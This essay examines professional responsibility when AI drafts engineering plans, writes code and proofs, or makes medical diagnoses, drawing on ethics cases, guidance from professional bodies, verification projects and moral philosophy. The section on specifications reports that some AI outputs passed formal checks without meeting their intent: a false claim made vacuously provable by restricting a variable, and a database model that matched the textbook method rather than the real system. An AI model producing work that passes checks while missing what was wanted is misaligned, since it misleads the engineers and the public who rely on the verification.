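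Gillum lost his licence over a connection that he had not examined himself. He had accepted responsibility for the structure when he sealed the drawings, and he had the authority to make sure that somebody did the calculation. An AI design tool could easily propose a change like the fabricator's, which was tidy and had good practical reasons behind it. An engineer who looked over the drawing without calculating the load on the nut would see nothing wrong.

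### A "high-level" review of AI's plans

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes opinions on cases. The Board cannot revoke a licence, but its opinions show how engineers interpret their duties. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) concerns an environmental engineer called Engineer A. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A had been monitoring. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the supervisor who used to review their drafts had retired. Engineer A turned to AI software that was new to the market and that they had never used.

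Engineer A checked the AI's draft of the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, but gave the AI's plans only a cursory review. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise happy with it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

| Question | The Board's answer | Main reasons |
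|---|---|---|
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report? | Partly | Engineer A was competent and checked the text, but shared the client's information without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the plans? | Using it was acceptable, but the way Engineer A used it was not | They did not maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans |
| Did they have to tell the client? | No, unless the contract required it | AI is like other design software, although openness is better when it plays a large part |

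The Board compares AI to an engineering intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, then question the intern's recommendations until she understands them. AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny. NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires involvement "from conception to completion" and explicitly excludes an engineer who reviews documents after they are prepared but took no part in the design.

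The Board treats the mistakes in the plans as evidence that the review was inadequate. They are good evidence, but the breach did not depend on them. If the AI had happened to produce plans without mistakes, Engineer A's glance at them would have been just as careless, and the client would probably never have found out.

It is harder to explain why the report passed, because the AI wrote the first draft of that too and Engineer A did most of the checking afterwards. Perhaps Engineer A's prompts and revisions counted as involvement, but the Board puts more weight on how carefully they checked the report and how well they knew the subject. This suggests that a thorough late review can sometimes be enough, which is more lenient than NSPE's definition. The leniency makes sense for a description of a chemical, because an expert can check each fact against a published source. It makes less sense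 for plans, because a reviewer who checks what is on the page can miss a safety feature that was left out.

On confidentiality, the Board reasons that uploading the client's information to an "open-source interface" amounted to putting it in the public domain. But "open-source" means that the software's code is public, and the information people enter into it can stay private. If Engineer A had run the program on their own computer, nobody else would have had to see the client's information. The Board is right that an engineer should find out where a client's data will go before entering it.

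Its position on disclosure is also unsettled. In the discussion, it argues that the AI had shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure under the rule that engineers must give credit to others, but in the conclusion it finds no duty to disclose. One could reconcile the two by treating disclosure as good practice rather than a duty, but the credit rule is a mandatory part of the code. The rule also seems a poor basis for disclosure, because an AI has no claim to credit. A better reason to disclose is that the client can then decide whether to ask for further checks.

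The Board has dealt with this kind of problem since at least 1990, when it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design but warned that such tools could become a substitute for judgment. In 1998 it considered the case of an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers design highways with a few clicks, even if they had never designed one before. He began to offer services in which he had no experience, and the Board found this unethical. Engineer A was in a better position, with enough knowledge to find the errors in the plans, but did not look for them.

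### What the professional bodies advise

An engineer who uses AI outside her own field may be unable to find its errors, however hard she looks. Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, warns in IIBEC's *Mishandling AI Tools Puts Engineers at Risk for Ethics Violations* (2025) that relying too much on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond their competence. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in one test recommended a drug associated with severe bleeding for a hypothetical patient who was already bleeding severely. She knows of no reports that the system harmed a real patient, and credits the doctors who weighed its advice against their own judgment, which they could do because they knew the drugs. North Carolina's guidelines accordingly forbid engineers to use AI to extend their competence.

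In Policy Statement 573, ASCE (2024) maintains that AI cannot be accountable or replace the judgment of a licensed engineer. The statement sets out a principle but does not specify how much an engineer must check.

The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an association of American engineering companies, published the more practical *Leading Through AI Risk* in August 2026. The report draws on 21 interviews with leaders of engineering firms, public clients, regulators, insurers, lawyers, AI consultants and technology vendors. The interviewees agreed that engineers stay responsible whatever tools they use, and the regulators added that responsible charge must not turn into passive oversight. One public client was indifferent to the tools and said, "I care whether the answer is right." That agreement about responsibility is less impressive than it looks, because a vendor loses nothing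 by saying that its customers should answer for its product.

These bodies differ most about records. North Carolina wants engineers to keep the AI's inputs and outputs as well as their own calculations. People in the ACEC interviews generally preferred to document engineering judgment rather than log every use of AI. A complete log would help an investigator find where an error began, but it would not contain the engineer's reasons for accepting the result. A note that she recalculated the load on a connection after a change to its rods would be more useful than a hundred pages of prompts. Some public clients are settling the matter with contract clauses on disclosure, confidentiality and acceptable uses of AI.

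The ACEC Research Institute also says lawyers may one day ask why an engineer did not use an AI to review her work. Doctors already have a similar worry about ignoring a tool that might have found a cancer.

British guidance is at an earlier stage. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members design heating, ventilation and lighting, published a position statement in November 2026. Traviss (2026), in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, says it covers AI's opportunities, risks and safeguards. The working group responsible for it included engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*. CIBSE's technical director, Mylona (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Building Services in 2026*, expects more emphasis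 on measuring how buildings perform in use. Such measurement is a good way to catch an AI's mistakes in a heating system, which an engineer can adjust after a cold winter, but mistakes in a walkway need to be caught before people use it.

Since 9 March 2026, a binding standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has allowed firms to check AI outputs at random when there are too many to check individually, though the firm stays accountable for every output. North Carolina's rule for engineers does not seem to allow random checks. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* gives the example of an AI that summarises a lease but misses how an unusual break clause affects the client. Random checks suit this kind of work if mistakes are easy to correct and similar mistakes recur. They would be a poor way to approve bridges, because each bridge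 has its own ground and loads, so finding that one is sound is little evidence that the next one is.

### Software that nobody seals

Most software developers have no seal. The body that runs American engineering licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the designer of a car's brakes may not need a licence either. Software companies rely instead on code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. The colleague normally sees the change only when it is finished, which would not amount to responsible charge under NSPE's definition.

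AI strains even this weaker check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

That is encouraging, but if the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the number of reversals also doubles. A team that made 1,000 changes a month and reversed 2% of them would go from 20 reversals to 40. Reversals also include only the mistakes that somebody has noticed, and the flaw in the Hyatt walkways went unnoticed for the year they stood.

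A steady reversal rate also doesn't establish who is still reviewing the code. Suppose the team used to spend half an hour on each change, or 500 hours a month. To review twice as many changes with the same care, it needs another 500 hours. Without them, reviewers must spend half as long on each change, pass some of the work to an AI or approve some changes unread. A manager who orders the doubling without allowing time for review has in effect chosen one of these outcomes.

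The deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, has called for software to become more like the older branches of engineering (O'Sullivan 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). NSPE argues in a position statement that anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. NSPE's members would gain from a wider licensing system, but the proposal also reflects a real inconsistency, since faulty hospital software can kill patients just as a faulty bridge can kill pedestrians. However, a licence would not give a reviewer more time, so it would help only if it gave her the authority to refuse changes she had no time to examine.

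### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that an AI should prove that its code is correct, so that no one has to depend on a reviewer. He would prefer code proved this way to any code written by hand. This is the hardest case for the judgment condition, because a proof could make it unnecessary for the professional to examine the work.

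The largest attempt so far is a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, after fixing bugs in some of them. Such verification used to be so slow that experts needed about 20 years of combined work to prove the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system.

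The project started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on large numbers of semi-random inputs to see if any of them crash it. It can find many bugs but can never try every possible input. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the program. Suppose a program copies a file, byte by byte, into a space that holds 100 bytes. If its counter starts at zero, rises by one with each byte, and stops the copying when it reaches 100, the program cannot write outside that space, however long the file is.

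Real proofs are far longer. Reading the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) at one line a second would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the AI can try again.

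According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 test programs on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, when it runs in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. This is a strong result, since many security flaws begin with a memory error. But the proof does not cover functions that the tests never call, or the same library on another kind of chip, where the machine instructions are different.

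Suppose an engineer is choosing software for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, and wants to use one of these libraries to read the dose from a prescription file. Her pump matches the conditions of the proof, so the library's error rate for crashes is zero. She would gain nothing by searching for crashes herself, and by the earlier arithmetic of review, any changes she made could only do harm. The strict reading of the judgment condition would still require her to search, which seems a good reason to reject that reading.

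North Carolina's guidelines pose the same problem. They require that work done with AI be reproducible without it, and no engineer could reproduce 180 million lines of proof by hand. A board that applied this wording literally would forbid some of the most reliable work an AI can produce. If the purpose is to let others confirm the result without trusting the AI, a proof meets the requirement better than most engineering calculations do, because anyone can run the checker again.

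### Choosing what to prove

The engineer's proof still doesn't show that the pump is safe. The library could read a dose of 1.0 mg as 10 mg without ever crashing, and the patient could die. Whoever wrote the fuzz test wanted to find crashes, not to define everything the library should do. For the pump, the engineer needs to prove a different property, such as that the dose delivered always equals the dose in the file.

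In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the verification company Runtime Verification identify two questions that a checker cannot settle. One is whether the mathematical model matches the real program. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this danger by proving properties of the compiled code itself, so the main remaining question is whether their model of the chip and the operating system is accurate.

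The other question is whether the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 45, because it is nine times as large. Researchers gave an AI the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 and asked for a formal version. The AI specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so no case can disprove the claim, and a checker will accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The checker could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% captured the intended meaning.

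Such mistakes can be easy to miss in ordinary engineering too. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains how TLA+, a language for specifying systems, can express the rule that at most one traffic light is ever green. But a junction where every light stays red for ever obeys that rule. An engineer could add a rule that each light must eventually turn green, but she would still have to think of the pedestrian who needs 20 seconds to cross. Wayne also notes that TLA+ cannot express some properties.

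A good specification sometimes exists already. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format conforms to the format's published standard. Programmers have used and argued about that standard for decades. No comparable document specifies what an infusion pump should do when a doctor orders ten times the usual dose. It could withhold the dose, sound an alarm or deliver the dose as ordered, and for a few patients the high dose is correct. An AI can prove that the pump follows whichever rule the engineer chooses, but she needs to discuss the rule with doctors and be able to defend it to a patient's family.

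*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that most of its staff's work went into the definitions and statements, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review. A full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of formal text, though the staff found this much easier than checking every argument by hand. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but is not much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the label for very different things.

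An engineer can therefore remain in responsible charge after giving up nearly all the work that engineers once supervised line by line. The pump's engineer must know which property the proof establishes, on which chip and for which inputs, and she must have the authority to reject the software if that property is the wrong one. She does not need to follow the proof itself, just as Gillum did not need to forge the steel. If she also lets the AI write the specification and seals the result without reading it, she is in the same position as Engineer A with the groundwater plans, even though the checker found no errors.

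## Whether a more accurate machine should decide

A proof checker can confirm an AI's proof, but nothing comparable can confirm a diagnosis before a doctor acts on it. A hospital can only compare how often its doctors and the AI have been right. If the AI has the better record, leaving the decision to a doctor is hard to defend. She will misdiagnose some patients whom the AI would have diagnosed correctly, and they will suffer so that her profession can keep its responsibility. The professional bargain requires doctors to put patients first, so it seems to require them to hand the decision to the AI.

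This objection depends on three claims: that the AI makes fewer errors, that human involvement wastes some of that advantage, and that a human decision gives patients nothing worth the extra errors. The arithmetic of review supports the second claim for very accurate systems, and Filler also thinks a commander can do wrong by refusing a better system. The first claim needs evidence, and the third depends on what people owe one another.

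### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and the internet, 22% without |
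| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

At these rates, the AI would get 47 more diagnoses right than a physician with reference works in every 100 very hard cases, and 33 more in every 100 typical emergencies.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the hard cases worked. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or the AI could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate AI, called the gatekeeper, had the full case record and revealed a finding only on request. If the physician or AI ordered a test the real patient had never had, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because replying that none was available would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Another AI graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counted as correct because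 the patient's treatment would have been much the same.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. They rank the three most likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, veto expensive tests that would reveal little, and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model without the panel attributed the illness to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and the patient admitted drinking it. MAI-DxO then confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

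The simulation left out much of medicine. None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the AI would find a disease in someone who had none. The physicians were generalists working alone, although in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. Everybody worked from text, so no physician could notice that a patient was grey and sweating. The study also ended at the diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital to test how well the system assesses patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

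Another study of emergency diagnoses found a smaller gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that this model also worked from text alone. The size of the AI's advantage in a hospital is therefore uncertain. But anyone who defends human decisions only by saying that doctors are more accurate will probably have to give up that defence for many diagnoses, now or soon.

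### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that people can lose something important when an AI decides about them, even if experts would have reached the same answer. Her main argument, which does not depend on accuracy, has five steps.

1. When a decision could change someone's life, those with a particular duty to him, such as his doctor or the judge in his case, owe him recognition respect.
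2. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, by endorsing it for this person while understanding what it will mean for his life.
3. An AI cannot do this.
4. A person who merely reports an AI's output does not do it either.
5. So those who leave the decision to an AI deny him recognition respect, even if the answer is right.

The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem that people earn, for example by being good surgeons. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. Nobody has to earn it, so a surgeon owes it even to a patient she dislikes.

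Responsibility gaps arise when something goes wrong, but Susienka's objection applies even when the AI decides correctly, so a more accurate AI would not answer it. She supports the third step by pointing out that AI has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability, whereas a doctor knows that she too will be ill one day. Susienka doubts that people should pass their obligations to an AI even if it acquired these capacities, because it would still lack the relationships people have with one another.

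Her objection to statistics is less convincing. She says she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". That is a fair complaint about software that judges people by their postcode, but doctors also learn what a drug does from its effects on other people. And MAI-DxO solved the hand sanitiser case by asking about something this particular patient had done.

The second step also requires less than it may seem to. A doctor can endorse an operation, knowing what it will mean for her patient, without having made the diagnosis herself. Susienka doubts that human approval is enough, because people rarely overrule software and can become scapegoats for it. But if the software is almost always right, a good doctor will rarely overrule it. She would fail her patient, though, if she never considered what the diagnosis means for him.

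Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as earlier advocates of such a right. Tasioulas argues that the way people reach a decision can matter as well as its result. But in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq examined the usual justifications and found that none supports a general right. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system that was inaccurate or discriminatory. European data protection law already gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

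### A patient, a refusal and a bridge

Suppose a man with a mysterious fever learns that his doctor would have a 36% chance of diagnosing it and an AI an 83% chance. He chooses the AI because he cares more about surviving than about being respected. If recognition respect means taking him seriously as a person, it must include taking his choice seriously, so a doctor who insisted on making the diagnosis herself would show him less respect. Susienka accepts that people may prefer an AI and does not want to stop them. Patients should therefore be able to waive any right to a human decision. But a hospital should not make waiving it the only practical choice, for example by offering the AI today and a doctor in six months.

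The patient also does not have to choose between living and being respected, because the AI can make the diagnosis and his doctor can sit down with him, explain it and help him decide what to do.

The argument has more force when a correct decision goes against the patient. Suppose two people need the only available liver. An algorithm predicts that one has an 80% chance of living another five years with it and the other a 20% chance, and the hospital gives it to the first. The algorithm's accuracy benefits other people but not the second patient. He can reasonably expect a doctor to take the time, perhaps an hour, to tell him in person, understand that he will probably die, check that the algorithm used the right blood tests, and reopen the case if it did not.

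A right to have people rank the patients would do much more harm. If a committee's choices led to five more deaths per 100 livers than the algorithm's, other patients would die because the refused patient had a right to a human ranking, and those patients are owed respect too. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a formula based on blood tests. Few people think this insults the patients, perhaps because doctors and officials chose the formula openly, can defend it and can make exceptions.

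A woman who walks across a bridge has no relationship with the engineer who designed it. The engineer never decided anything about her in particular and may have died before she was born. Susienka's examples are doctors, judges and citizens, and her first step does not apply to an engineer and a stranger. If an AI's bridges collapse less often, the woman cannot complain that no human calculated the loads. But she can fairly expect whoever set the requirements to have taken account of people like her. An engineer who forgets that some pedestrians use wheelchairs fails to give those people proper weight, even though they will never meet.

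Some engineers do make decisions about identifiable people. In May 2011, when the Mississippi threatened to flood Cairo, Illinois, Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers ordered his staff to blow up a levee. This lowered the river but flooded about 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland and around 100 homes. An AI might have forecast the river better than his staff did. But the people who lost their homes could expect someone to make that choice knowing that they lived there, and to defend it to them afterwards. Susienka's argument applies to this kind of engineering, but to hardly any of the calculation behind a footbridge.

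### Delegating the decision to harm

Susienka sets autonomous weapons aside because soldiers do not have a doctor's relationship with the people their decisions affect. The philosopher Linda Eggert examines the delegation of decisions about whom to harm. A soldier who shoots a civilian without justification breaches a duty and violates her right not to be harmed. An AI has neither rights nor duties in the ordinary sense. If a right is violated only when someone breaches a duty, then a civilian whom an autonomous weapon kills when no human is at fault seems merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning.

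Eggert rejects that conclusion. She argues that programming the weapon to act as though it had duties would not solve the problem, because the weapon would not be acting for moral reasons. She thinks people owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents that can recognise moral considerations and want to get them right. For the same reason, a society would not appoint a psychopath as a judge.

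A weapon that kills a civilian differs from lightning because an army sent it, and the army has duties to her. Even if every officer took proper care, the army chose to expose her to the risk and owes her family an explanation and compensation.

A weapon's lack of moral understanding can also make its attacks hard to judge. Suppose it destroys an arms factory and kills ten people who live next door. Many philosophers think it matters whether the attacker aimed at those people to spread terror or accepted their deaths as a side effect of destroying the factory. If nobody can tell why the weapon selected that building at that moment, we can't know which kind of attack it was. A commander can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the target and the purpose of the attack herself.

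Eggert thinks the weapon's deficiency is a reason not to use it, but that other reasons can outweigh it. She thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that someone could answer for it. If human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians on a set of missions and an autonomous weapon would kill four, saving six people seems clearly to outweigh the deficiency. If both would kill ten, the army should use the crews. Eggert does not say how to choose if the numbers were ten and nine, and probably no general formula could settle such cases.

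### What people say they want

If patients can waive the right to a human decision, it matters how many would. In a 2023 experiment by Christopher Robertson and colleagues, more than 2,000 Americans imagined choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic for a diagnosis. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the human and 47.1% the AI. Telling participants that the AI had proved more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by about 48%, enough to increase a group's support for the AI from 45% to 55%. Whether the illness was leukaemia or sleep apnoea made no significant difference.

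Accuracy matters to people, but many still choose a human when they are told the AI is better. Some may not believe the claim. Others may worry that an AI will overlook what is unusual about them, a concern Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge identified in 2019. This resembles Susienka's complaint about statistics, but it is partly a worry about getting the wrong answer, so an AI that asked better questions than a doctor might remove it.

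Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They objected less if the machine only advised a human.

These studies asked about hypothetical cases, and all are older than the systems now in use. People who have since received good advice from an AI may answer differently, and a patient with an undiagnosed fever may care more about accuracy than a healthy survey respondent. Public opinion also cannot establish what a doctor owes a patient. But with opinion evenly divided, a hospital would be unwise to impose either a human or an AI on everyone.

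### Facts for the machine and risks for a person

A hospital could instead have the AI establish the facts, such as how likely a nodule is to be cancer, and have a person choose which risks to accept. Parsons and Rodman favour something close to this. The same division suits software engineering, where an engineer can choose what the software must do and leave an AI to prove that it does it.

The division is easiest to see in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the nodule is cancer, *M* the harm of leaving a cancer untreated and *H* the harm of an unnecessary operation. Operating is the better choice if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

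*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

Suppose the AI estimates *p* at 30%. A retired man who considers an unnecessary operation a quarter as bad as an untreated cancer should have the operation, because his threshold is 20%. A singer who considers them equally bad should wait, because his threshold is 50%. A more accurate AI would give both men a better estimate of *p*, but it would not show that either was wrong about *H*. This arrangement largely answers the accuracy objection, because nobody overrules the AI on what it does better. It also gives each man a doctor who can think about what the choice means for him.

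However, many outputs that look like facts already contain a choice. An AI that reports only "cancer" or "benign" uses a threshold, and whoever set it has made that choice for both men. Susienka gives the example of a bank's software, whose designers might rather turn away some reliable borrowers than lend to unreliable ones. Reporting the probability of cancer instead solves this problem for the nodule.

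Someone still has to decide when to stop the tests that produce the probability. In the earlier version of Microsoft's study, one configuration of MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400, and another diagnosed 85.5% correctly at about $7,200. Choosing the second would cost roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. No medical fact determines whether that is worth paying, and a hospital would normally decide the question before any particular patient arrived.

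The triage trap can also arise in diagnosis, since the AI affects which possibilities the doctor sees. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which language models were good at final diagnoses but worse at listing what else might explain the symptoms. Suppose a disease has only a 2% chance of being the cause but would kill the patient by morning. Whether to list it depends on how bad it would be to miss, as well as how likely it is.

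Even accurate wording can influence a choice. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that fewer people favored surgery for lung cancer when told that 10% of patients die than when told that 90% survive. An AI that describes the risks must use some wording, so a patient may need someone to restate the same figures another way.

In war, people can disagree about the categories themselves. Software may estimate that a man has a 90% chance of being a militant, but someone had to decide whether "militant" includes a cook, a driver or a person who fought two years ago. The laws of war generally protect civilians except while they take a direct part in fighting, and lawyers disagree about what counts as taking a direct part. A commander who accepts the label as a fact is letting whoever defined it decide whom she may kill.

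The division also fails if an AI can predict people's choices. When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask his family what he would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives guess correctly about 68% of the time. Suppose an AI that had read a man's messages and medical records could guess correctly 85% of the time. The risks he would accept would then be another fact that the AI could establish more reliably than his wife. If doctors ask her only to find out his wishes, she should usually defer to the AI. But he may have wanted her to decide, even if she sometimes chose a treatment he would have refused. While he is well, he can write down whose answer the doctors should follow.
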